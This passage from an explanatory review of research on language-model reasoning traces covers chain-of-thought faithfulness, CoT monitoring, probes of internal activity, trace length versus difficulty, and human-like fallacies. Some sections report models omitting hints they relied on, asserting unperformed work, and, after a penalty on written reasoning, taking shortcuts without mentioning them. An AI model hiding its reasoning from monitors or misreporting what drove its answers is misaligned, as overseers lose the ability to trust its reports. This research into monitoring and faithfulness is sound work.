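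A separate word search found language about the hints in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, though answers may omit the hints simply because they are short. Either way, someone who sees only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgments.

Cornish and Rogers (2025), as cited by Young, found another asymmetry when they gave R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A trace that derives the right solution may therefore depend on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it.

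### Errors with no hint to conceal

A hint test measures whether a model discloses an influence that someone has planted, but a model that misreads a grid may have nothing to disclose. If the model writes that (1,1) is open when it is a wall, the trace is faithful if the model's internal activity also represents the cell as open, and unfaithful if it represents the wall correctly. Someone trying to fix the model needs to know which of these happened, and a hint test can't distinguish them.

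A high score for mentioning hints is also weak evidence that a model would accurately report how it read a maze. A hint is easy to mention because it is usually a single sentence that names an answer. A misreading can involve many cells, and the model may not represent it as a mistake.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful traces without planting anything in the prompt. They asked models to compare two things, then reversed the question. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the published trace it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts,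 and in the published trace it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

Each trace looks reasonable alone, but no single rule would produce both. Arcuschin and colleagues ran 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if its two questions differed in accuracy by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias toward yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%. R1's was 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget had two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%.

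The lowest rates may not reflect unfaithfulness. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, which is more than enough to account for all of R1's cases. The higher rates need another explanation, which may be that rewording a question leads a model to recall different facts and report them faithfully. In the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts with no change of argument. In another 18%, the argument changed but the facts did not, so different recall cannot explain those pairs.

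A similar test for mazes would swap the start and the goal, which leaves every wall in place. If a model's traces regularly treat the cell (1,1) as open in one direction and as a wall in the other, they can't both report the same stable reading of the grid. But this test would miss a model that misreads the cell the same way every time.

A researcher could also test the reasons in a trace by changing the maze. Suppose a trace gives a wall at (2,1) as the reason for turning back. If the model still turns back after the researcher removes that wall, something else was probably responsible. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses similar counterfactual experiments to test explanations of ordinary model behavior. It reports traces that leave out an important part of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted what the model did, even though the traces do not assert a false cause.

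#### Illogical steps in correct solutions

Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. One problem is to find all positive integers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, gives the correct answer, n = 1. For n = 2, it tries a single set of numbers, which fails. It then writes that "careful examination of the constraints" has ruled out every larger n, though the trace contains no such examination.

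They call such steps unfaithful because the model never flags them as illogical, even though stronger models often identify the fault when asked about the same step separately. This doesn't quite follow, because a model can make a bad inference while writing and detect it on a second reading, as people do. In that case, the trace would faithfully report bad reasoning. The Putnam example is more convincing than most because the trace describes work as done without showing it.

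They conclude that a trace is more useful for casting doubt on an answer than for confirming it. A visible flaw in it is a reason to distrust the argument, but a trace without flaws may still omit what determined the answer.

### When a model needs its trace

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) defend traces in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They point out that the well-known failures came from questions that models could answer without a trace, where a model can compute its answer internally and then write a justification. They argue that if a model can't reach the answer without writing, it has to do its reasoning in the text, which makes the trace much more informative. In their experiments, models had great difficulty hiding the relevant reasoning when the task required them to write it out.

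Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested whether this is enough. One of their tasks was to choose among ten thyroid conditions using a patient's test results, history and personal details. They removed one detail at a time and measured how often Qwen3 8B still gave the correct diagnosis. This gives a minimum for the share of correct answers that the detail influenced:

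minimum share influenced = (accuracy with the detail − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the detail

If accuracy is 50% with the detail and 40% without it, the detail must have influenced at least 20% of the correct answers. To make sure the trace was necessary, Bürger and colleagues kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without one.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in these cases, and a detail recorded as "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either one as a reason. Bürger and colleagues then checked whether the model could have applied these details only after writing the trace. They took traces written without the detail, kept the reasoning fixed, and added the detail to the prompt at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7%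 of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the writing of the trace, even though the trace did not mention it.

These results narrow the argument for necessary traces but do not overturn it. A model may need its trace to reach an answer and still leave out something that affected the trace's direction. Bürger and colleagues suspect that traces become reliable about a matter when the model has to spend many consecutive tokens on it. Their evidence comes from models with at most 31 billion parameters, and they assume that a good trace would mention any detail with a measurable effect.

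#### The trace as working state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that readers should not treat a trace as an explanation at all. They compare a model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard but whose memory is erased every ten seconds. Between erasures, the person can read the board and add one word. The board will hold whatever the person needs to continue, such as an intermediate result, but it need not show how they got that result.

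Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number comes from a formula that uses all the earlier ones:

C(n) = C(0)C(n−1) + C(1)C(n−2) + … + C(n−1)C(0)

A program that computes 42 from the earlier numbers 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 needs those numbers, but a list of them does not explain the formula. The program could also add 10 to each number before storing it, writing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract 10 whenever it reads the list. It would still compute 42, but someone who didn't know about the added 10 would misread every entry.

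The second part of the example shows only that a private code is possible. The word-problem study by Puduppully and colleagues is evidence against one in small models trained on correct traces. When these models answered correctly, the answer nearly always fitted the numbers they had written, even after they had written a wrong quantity.

A working state can also be useful for diagnosis even if it doesn't explain the computation. If the list of Catalan numbers had 15 in place of 14, a reader could find the error without knowing which formula the program used.

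#### Long mazes and easy puzzles

In a long maze, a model may have to write down its current cell and the branches it has not tried, because later moves depend on them. If it writes the wrong cell and continues from there, the mistake is probably in the computation, not just the description. But its stated reason for choosing a branch can be missing or invented without disrupting the search, because the next move depends on which branch it took, not why. A general tendency to move toward the goal could therefore affect many choices without being stated, much as the patient's sex affected the diagnoses.

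On an easy puzzle, even the written positions may not affect the answer. A model that can solve the 3×3 maze without a trace does not need the route it writes out, so an illegal move in that route is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

To test whether a model needs its trace, it is better to measure how often it succeeds without writing one than to rely on the size of the maze, since the models trained on swapped traces solved 30×30 mazes without a relevant trace. By that measure, GPT-5.5 needed its hidden reasoning for most of the MazeBench pictures it solved.

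### Comparing the text with internal activity

Some researchers look inside the network to find out when a model settles on its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using three methods:

- They trained probes, small classifiers that predict the model's final answer from its internal activity.
- They cut the trace off partway and made the model answer at once.
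- They gave the same partial trace to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked whether the text had settled on an answer.

On MMLU, a set of questions that mostly require recall, the first two methods could identify the final answer long before Gemini could. In one trace, R1 writes that it needs to recall what "New World Order" meant, then goes through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was over 90% from the start and never changed. Boppana and colleagues call such text "performative".

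On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer usually emerged more gradually. The table shows the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and Gemini's improved over the trace. A value near zero means that predictions from the internal activity and from the text improved at about the same rate.

| Model | Recall questions | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
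| DeepSeek R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

For R1, the gap was much smaller on hard questions than on easy ones. For GPT-OSS, the gap on hard questions was still about half as large as on easy ones, so difficulty alone does not guarantee that a trace keeps up with the model's computation.

A model made to answer halfway through a trace gives its best guess at that point, but the guess may not be final because the model could still be checking it. In another R1 trace, about Python syntax, the probe gave one answer 90% confidence until a difference between two versions of the language came up in the trace. The text and the probe's prediction then both switched to another answer.

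Boppana and colleagues also found that expressions of doubt, such as reconsidering or backtracking, usually reflect real uncertainty. They write that these expressions occur almost exclusively in traces with large internal shifts, but their counts support a weaker claim. Traces in which the probe's confidence stayed high throughout had 0.020 expressions of doubt per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. A model that writes "wait" is therefore more likely to be uncertain, but many of these expressions appear when the probe detects no doubt. Their timing also had no consistent relationship to the timing of the internal shifts.

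#### What early settling means for an error

A mistake that appears in the trace after the model has settled on an answer is unlikely to have caused that answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) trains a probe to detect the point after which the answer no longer changes. In most of its tests, the probe found this point in over 90% of traces. A similar probe could show whether an illegal move in a maze came before or after the model had settled on its route. Routes would be harder to probe than answers to four-option multiple-choice questions, however, because there are far more possible routes.

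Reasoning models make some decisions before the trace begins. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that, before a model had written any visible reasoning, simple probes could predict whether it would call an outside tool.

However, models don't always settle on an answer early. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped a model after each step of its reasoning and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 2% after the first step, 14% after the second, 27% after the third and 56% after the full chain. Of the questions the model eventually got right, it could answer fewer than 4% correctly after one step.

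The same study identified a problem with experiments that edit a trace and check whether the answer changes. When the model was given a completed chain, it tended to copy the answer stated in the text instead of working through the steps again. If a researcher corrupts an early step but leaves the last line intact, the model may therefore appear not to use its reasoning, even though it depended on each step while writing the chain. The same tendency may also explain why models in the multilingual study copied a planted final value.

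In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) studied how such edits affect a model's internal activity. They inserted flawed steps into traces in which Qwen3 4B judged whether requests were safe. In easy cases, the model's internal activity soon returned to its earlier course, while in hard cases it stayed different for many steps. But they had defined hard cases as those in which errors in the trace damaged the model's performance, so we would expect a lasting internal change.

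#### An account that differs from the mechanism

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match how it computed the sum. One pathway estimates the sum, while another uses the final 6 and 9 to determine that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

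This shows that a model can describe a standard method it did not use. It is weaker evidence about long traces, because the model explained its method after answering and could do the sum without writing anything down. If it had added two very long numbers digit by digit, each written digit and carry could have been part of the calculation.

The equivalent test for a maze would compare the grid in a trace with the grid in the model's internal activity. But the small maze-trained models known to form internal maps did not write reasoning traces. A researcher who found both an internal map and a written trace in the same model could tell whether an illegal move came from a wrong map or from a mistake in writing the trace.

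#### Translating activity into words

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (October 2026), Wang, He and colleagues try to detect unfaithful traces with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. For each internal state, the tool identifies the words that the state makes the model more likely to write. The researchers track these words across the network's layers and from the start of the trace to the end. A classifier then learns which patterns accompany faithful and unfaithful traces.

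The results are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing would score 50%. Across five sets of questions, the method averaged 74.9% with one model and 73.7% with another, compared with 65.5% and 64.4% for the best alternatives. On questions of deductive logic, the method scored 71.9% and 68.8%.

These scores show less about the models' computation than the title suggests. Most of the traces came from other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose internal activity outsiders can't examine. Wang and colleagues fed the finished traces to Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B and recorded their internal activity, so the method detects how one model processes another's text. Four of the five sets also use labels from *FaithCoT-Bench*, which experts assigned by reading the traces. Researchers would have to record a model's internal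 activity while it writes a trace to find out whether the trace matches the computation behind it.

Developers can do this with their own models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that giving a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Tools that do this translation are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses in production, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. *Would this change your answer?* gives an outside reason for caution, since interpretability tools gave no improvement in its tests on Qwen3 8B with reasoning turned on.

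### Training can hide an error without removing it

Penalizing bad behavior that appears in traces can make the traces less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading the traces would have seen a large improvement, much of which was only a change in what the model wrote. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize the content of a model's reasoning.

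The same could happen with navigation errors. If a developer penalized every written move into a wall, a model might learn to read mazes more accurately, or it might learn to leave doubtful moves out of the trace. A simulator that checked only the trace would find fewer errors in both cases.

Models rewarded only for their answers may also fail to disclose what they relied on. Chen and colleagues found, according to Young, that models taught by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

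Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, tried to use training to make traces more faithful. In one version, while training updates the model, the part of the network that produces the answer can draw on the trace but not directly on the prompt. Training therefore favors traces that contain the information needed to produce the answer. A model trained this way on mazes would have less opportunity to find a route from the maze description while writing an irrelevant search. Jia and colleagues tested this approach and three related ones on arithmetic with hints, code repair and mathematics, using models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They report that the models' shortcuts became more visible in their traces.

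The improvement is hard to measure. Before using their own measures of faithfulness, Jia and colleagues compared them with a hint test. Qwen3 8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 did so in 54.3%. One of the team's measures, based on how much the answer changes when the model cannot use its trace, ranked the two models in the opposite order. Even when a model's answer depends strongly on its trace, a person may not be able to understand the trace, because the model could encode the information it needs in text that means something different to the reader.

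## Does a longer trace mean a harder problem, as longer thinking does for people?

The length of a trace is easy to measure, even if its words are an unreliable account of what the model computed. The model does one pass through its network for each token, so a longer trace means more computation. Psychologists similarly use the time people take to solve a problem as a sign of how much mental work it requires. Outsiders can also count tokens for some models whose traces they cannot read, as Shojaee and colleagues did for OpenAI's o3-mini.

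But the computation a model does may differ from what the problem needs. A model may write a long trace because the problem is hard, because it is repeating itself or because its training favored long traces. To be a useful sign of difficulty, length should at least increase as problems get harder.

### Solving times and token counts in SPaRC

A longer trace often doesn't mean a harder puzzle in SPaRC. Kaesberg and colleagues timed people on its path-drawing puzzles and counted the tokens in the traces of two open-weight models, R1 70B and Alibaba's QwQ 32B.

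| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's average time (seconds) | 10.7 | 18.3 | 26.7 | 60.7 | 131.5 |
| People's median time (seconds) | 7.1 | 13.7 | 15.6 | 28.8 | 85.6 |
| QwQ's average tokens | 14,433 | 14,201 | 13,983 | 14,073 | 13,114 |
| R1 70B's average tokens | 7,647 | 9,120 | 9,375 | 10,134 | 9,990 |
| Puzzles QwQ solved | 20.9% | 5.9% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
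| Puzzles R1 70B solved | 17.4% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

People took about 12 times as long on the hardest puzzles as on the easiest. Kaesberg and colleagues report that reasoning models used only about 5% more tokens, and conclude that the models don't scale their reasoning effectively. But the 5% combines a 9% decrease for QwQ with a 31% increase for R1.

Even R1's increase in trace length may not reflect more reasoning. Board size has the largest weight in SPaRC's difficulty formula, and a larger board takes more text to describe. Qwen 2.5 72B, an ordinary chat model, wrote 47% more on the hardest puzzles than on the easiest and solved almost no puzzles at any level.

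The comparison with people also mostly sets the time people take to succeed against the number of tokens QwQ writes before it fails. People solved at least 94% of the puzzles at every level, while QwQ failed on 79% of even the easiest. Comparing only solved puzzles would be fairer, but QwQ solved just 29, with 18 at the easiest level and none at the hardest.

### Shorter traces near the point of collapse

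In the Apple study, Shojaee and colleagues found that traces grew longer as puzzles got larger, then became shorter near the size at which a model's accuracy fell to zero, although most were well below the output limit. Trace length dropped most for o3-mini and less for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers see this as evidence of a fundamental limit on how these models scale their reasoning.

A model might also write less because it describes a general method instead of listing every move, or because it stops to avoid a very long answer, as in the case Lawsen cited. A token count isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, or which side of the peak a puzzle is on, since a moderately hard puzzle and one far beyond the model's ability could produce the same count.

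A long trace can make the smallest puzzles seem harder than they are. On these puzzles, versions of the models that wrote no reasoning trace did as well as the reasoning versions, or better, with fewer tokens, so much of what the reasoning versions wrote was unnecessary.

### Seven tasks where length follows human time

The best evidence that longer traces reflect harder problems comes from *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, PNAS, 2025). They compared people's response times with the length of models' traces on seven tasks. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they counted tokens instead of seconds because a model's speed depends heavily on its hardware.

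Two later studies reused these tasks and describe the human data. The figures below for the first six tasks come from *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026), and those for the last task come from *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026).

| Task | Problems | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic written in digits | 84 | 60 people across both arithmetic tasks |
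| Arithmetic written in words | 84 | (same group) |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 people |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 people |
| Relational reasoning, such as putting things in order | 84 | 310 people |
| Intuitive judgments about causes | 144 | 58 people |
| ARC, inferring a rule from colored grids | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

DeepSeek R1 tended to produce longer traces on problems that took people longer. Among problems of the same task, the correlation between trace length and human time averaged 0.57. Between the tasks' average trace lengths and average human times, it was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and R1 the fewest tokens, while ARC took the most of both.

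A correlation of 0.57 is substantial, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation within a typical task. The 0.97 comes from just seven averages, so by the usual formula the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.8 to nearly 1. Some of the match may also come from reading and writing. In ARC, people have to fill in a grid cell by cell, and a model has to describe grids in text, so both would take longer than on a short sum even if the reasoning were equally hard.

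On the ARC puzzles alone, the match is much weaker. Han-yu Wang found rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30 for five reasoning models, and −0.05 for DeepSeek V3, which wrote no separate reasoning trace. Trace length therefore only weakly predicts which grid puzzles take people longer.

The study led to an exchange of letters in PNAS. One critic, Dujmović, argued that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues accepted that the match does not establish a shared algorithm, but replied that a trace's length can predict how long people take even if the trace is not faithful. This is right, since length and content are separate measures, but it also means that a good match in length is no reason to trust a trace's content.

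### What happens when the effort setting changes?

OpenAI's gpt-oss models let users choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. Hu and Wang tested two of them at all three settings on the PNAS tasks other than ARC. Across tasks, the correlation between trace length and human time was about 0.89 at every setting, and the average match within tasks barely changed. They conclude that models learn during training how to distribute tokens among problems, and that the setting does not change this.

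However, the setting barely changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as much at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang acknowledge that an unchanged match is uninformative if the setting doesn't change trace length, and they suggest that the setting limits the maximum length rather than controlling the actual length. The experiment supports this, but it can't show that the match would hold if the length did change. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive.

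Their arithmetic comparisons are more useful. They checked whether models wrote more for subtraction than addition, for sums that require carrying, for three numbers instead of two, and for two-digit numbers instead of one-digit ones. The harder version had the longer average trace in 47 of 48 comparisons. The 48 were 16 comparisons repeated at three similar settings, but the pattern is still consistent. Carrying clearly slowed people down when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model's traces showed a similar difference. The amount of text in the question would not easily explain that difference on its own.

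The type of training may matter too. Hu and Wang cite an earlier study in which the average correlation within tasks was 0.64 for models trained by reinforcement learning, but 0.34 for models trained to imitate the traces of such models. In SPaRC, however, the traces of R1 70B, which learned by imitation, grew with difficulty, while QwQ's did not.

### Familiar and unfamiliar mazes

The small models that Stechly and colleagues trained on records of A* searches allow a more exact test. A maze's difficulty here is the number of operations A* needs to solve it, which determines the length of a correct trace. The table compares the correct length with the length of traces from a model trained on loop-free mazes.

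| Test mazes | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, as in training | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Randomly scattered walls | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so it depends on the actual lengths. The rank correlation uses only their order, so it would be 1 if the model always wrote a longer trace for a harder maze, no matter how much longer.

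A few extremely long traces can create a large gap between the Pearson and rank correlations. Suppose 100 mazes need between 1,000 and 2,980 tokens, in steps of 20, and a model writes exactly the right length for 99 of them. On the maze that needs 2,000 tokens, it continues to 32,000. That one point is so far from the line that the Pearson correlation falls to about 0.19, but the rank correlation is still about 0.99 because only one trace is badly out of order. Stechly and colleagues' models often continued to their 32,000-token limit on problems they failed, which is a likely reason for the gap between 0.40 and 0.98.

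The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it seems that a model adapts its effort. This model was trained to reproduce A* traces, so on familiar mazes a good copy will be longer whenever the search is longer.

The 0.02 is also hard to interpret because the same model solved none of the mazes with random walls. The relationship between length and difficulty could have disappeared because the mazes were unfamiliar, because the model could not solve them, or for both reasons.

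In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested the model on 100 grids with no walls. A person could solve these at a glance, but the model produced a valid plan for only five, and some of its traces reached the length limit. They conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how hard it is to compute. Their results show that an easy but unfamiliar problem can produce a very long trace. The study can't establish whether length rises steadily with unfamiliarity, because it compared types of maze without measuring how far each was from the training data.

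### Why do the results differ?

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in whether the models could solve the problems. Reasoning models solved nearly all the arithmetic in the PNAS data, and trace length closely followed difficulty. In SPaRC they failed on most puzzles, and in the Apple study their traces became shorter just as they stopped succeeding. A model that can carry out a solution will usually need more text for a problem with more steps, but if it can't, the length depends on when it stops attempting one.

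On the ARC puzzles, however, Han-yu Wang found that a typical failed trace was about 2.2 times as long as a successful one. Harder puzzles probably explain some of this difference, but failed traces were still longer when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle. Among people, by contrast, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, partly because some people gave up early.

Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang's same-puzzle comparison is between different models and doesn't show that a given model is more likely to fail when it writes more. On relational reasoning, the direction of the result depended on the method of analysis. Models may keep searching when a puzzle is somewhat too hard and stop early when it is much too hard, which would explain why failures were long on ARC but short in the Apple study. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

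Familiarity probably matters as well. Claude went wrong much earlier in River Crossing than in Tower of Hanoi, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest this is because large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training. Models tend to fail on unfamiliar problems, so these studies can't separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of failure.

The range of difficulty also affects a correlation. A match is easier to find across tasks as different as addition and ARC than across problems of similar difficulty, which may help explain why the correlation is higher across tasks than within them. The range of difficulty can't explain QwQ's flat token counts in SPaRC, though, because people's times there varied twelvefold.

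The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test of ten models on 40 tasks, each with variants of different difficulty. Most models wrote more on the harder variants. But when researchers combined two mathematics problems into one question, none of the models used about as many tokens as it had used in total on the two problems separately. A model can therefore write longer traces for harder problems without the length being proportional to the work required.

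The time people spend thinking is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) examined over 12 million games and found that players thought longer in positions where more thinking was more beneficial. Someone may move quickly in a very hard position if further thought is unlikely to help. A short trace for a puzzle the model can't solve could in principle be a sensible use of effort, but its length would still be a poor measure of the puzzle's difficulty.

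### Using length in a diagnosis

Trace length is most useful for comparing one model's traces on problems of the same familiar type, when the model can solve most of them. An unusually long trace is then a reason to look more closely at that problem. Length is much less useful for comparing different models. On SPaRC's easiest puzzles, QwQ wrote almost twice as many tokens as R1 70B but solved only slightly more puzzles.

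The length of a trace also does not show what went wrong. After adjusting for length, Han-yu Wang found that failed ARC traces had more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", while failed relational-reasoning traces repeated more five-word sequences. So of two equally long traces, one could come from a model that keeps changing its approach and the other from a model stuck in a loop. Counting repeated phrases can help distinguish them, but finding the first error still requires checking the steps.

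## Do models make the same mistakes as people?

The same puzzles can be hard for both people and models, even if they make different mistakes on them. This matters for diagnosis because readers often explain a model's error as they would a person's, by calling a step careless or confused. Such an explanation is more plausible if people and models make similar mistakes.

Suppose that a person and a model each solve 70 of the same 100 logic puzzles. Their mistakes could be alike in three ways:

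- They have equal accuracy. This is already true, whichever puzzles they failed.
- They fail on the same items. Two unrelated sets of 30 failures would share about nine puzzles, so an overlap of 25 would be strong evidence of this.
- They give the same wrong answer for the same reason.

The last of these is the hardest to establish. In the puzzle about three houses, a person and a model might both put Ben in house 2. The person may have read "to the right of" as "next door to", while the model may have overlooked house 3, so correcting one error would not correct the other.

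### Fallacies that a theory predicts

Researchers can study the reasons for a mistake by starting from a theory of why people make it. According to the erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means "relating to questions"), people treat what they know as a question with several possible answers. When new information arrives, they keep the answer that fits it best and drop the others. This is efficient but can eliminate an answer that is still possible. People can recover the lost answers by asking further questions.

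Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, illustrate the theory with a card problem:

1. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
2. Sally has a king.

In the cited human data, 60% of people said it follows that Mary has an ace. According to the theory, Sally's king matches the first possibility, so people drop the second and are left with Mary's ace. The conclusion doesn't follow, because both premises would also be true if Sally had a king, John had a queen, another player had a jack and Mary had no ace.

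Richardson and colleagues used a program based on the theory to generate 383 problems, each with a fallacy that the theory predicts. They set the problems in invented worlds, such as an alchemist's laboratory, and asked 38 models what followed, if anything. They then calculated what share of each model's errors were the predicted ones:

fallacy rate = predicted fallacies / all wrong answers

This rate tended to be higher for stronger models, as ranked by Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.36, which is real but modest. Accuracy averaged 40.6% and had no relationship with a model's ranking. The study also detected no relationship between ranking and fallacies as a share of all answers. The result is therefore about the mix of errors and doesn't show that stronger models commit more fallacies overall.

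Reversing the premises often helps people avoid this kind of fallacy, and it also helped the models. It turned 65% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fallacies and 20% of Gemma 3 27B's into correct answers. Some of those answers might have changed on a second run anyway, so rerunning the problems in the original order would be a useful comparison. Still, an order effect is better evidence than a matching answer that people and models make the mistake for the same reason, because the theory explains why order should matter.

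The study compares models' errors with a theory's predictions, and its main results include no human answers to the 383 problems. Richardson and colleagues also point out that models may have learned fallacies from human reasoning in their training data, so they could give the same answers as people through a different process. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the reasoning models had only 2,400 tokens for thinking.

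The strongest models do not share another well-known human error. People find it hard to separate an argument's logic from its content, so they tend to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, whether or not the conclusion was believable. Some weaker models seemed to rely more on plausibility.

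The two findings are compatible. A weak model might make 60 errors, 15 of them typical of people, while a strong one makes ten errors, five of them typical of people. The share of human-like errors would double from 25% to 50%, even though their number fell by two thirds.

### Failing on the same questions

A more direct test is to give people and models the same questions. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used 160 questions about which of two events better explains a short story. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers end up having to make something seem like part of the act. The options are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance, and the second is correct.

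The 120 participants answered 82.5% correctly on the questions that DeepSeek R1 got right, but only 47.8% on those it got wrong. The pattern held across the eight models in the study. People's accuracy was 48.7% on questions that at least three quarters of the models failed. This is clear evidence that people and models tend to fail the same questions. It is little evidence that they fail for the same reasons, because with only two options, everyone who fails a question gives the same wrong answer.

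Arthur argues that these shared errors suggest the models were reasoning rather than recalling memorized answers. But a doubtful answer key could produce the same pattern. Judging by the reported averages, R1 failed only about 17 questions, and people were split almost evenly on them. Some of those questions may have two good answers. The creators of the original dataset also kept the pairs of explanations that were hardest for a language model to tell apart, which could have favored ambiguous ones.

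*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on 433 everyday questions. One reads: "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove." Does the soup get warmer or colder? It should get colder, since it isn't on the stove, but both people and models tend to choose "warmer".

The questions fell into 11 categories, each asked in two ways, which gives 22 averages. Models were scored by how much more probable they made the right answer than the wrong one. Across the 22 averages, the scores of the best-fitting model, Gemma 4 12B, had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy. With so few points, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.75 to 0.95, and a typical model would fit less well, since this was the best of many. Averages also hide differences between individual questions. In a follow-up that changed only the object in a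 scene, such as from coffee to stew, the correlation was 0.40.

The follow-up shows that people can be erratic. While 79% correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Participants who got a question wrong were much more likely than others to get it wrong again later, so the errors weren't just lapses of attention.

A model's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how closely it resembled people. People averaged 71%, and Gemma 4 31B scored about the same, but the smaller Gemma that resembled them most scored only 61%. R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

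#### Do the shared errors have a shared cause?

Studdiford and Lupyan think people and models both answer by matching patterns, so the particular objects in a scene affect the answer even when they shouldn't. To test this in the models, they looked at attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between tokens. Some heads responded mostly to the objects in a question, such as a painting or a mountain, and others mostly to the abstract relation, such as "north of".

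Turning off the object-sensitive heads made a model's answers much less like people's than turning off random heads did. Turning off the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than turning off random ones. This supports the idea that pattern matching causes the models' human-like answers. However, turning off the object-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more, so some of the change may reflect general damage to the model.

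Nobody can do the same experiment on the human participants. A person may choose "warmer" on the assumption, sensible in conversation, that speakers rarely mention a stove for no reason. That would be a different cause from the one found in the models. The study therefore shows that people and models give similar wrong answers, but it identifies a probable cause only for the models.

It also examined R1's traces, but only their length. The traces were longer on questions that fewer people answered correctly, and this held after adjusting for the type of question and another model's answers. Since R1 got most of the questions right, this suggests that the same questions were harder for R1 too, but it doesn't show that the traces contained the mistakes people made.

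### What people say while they think

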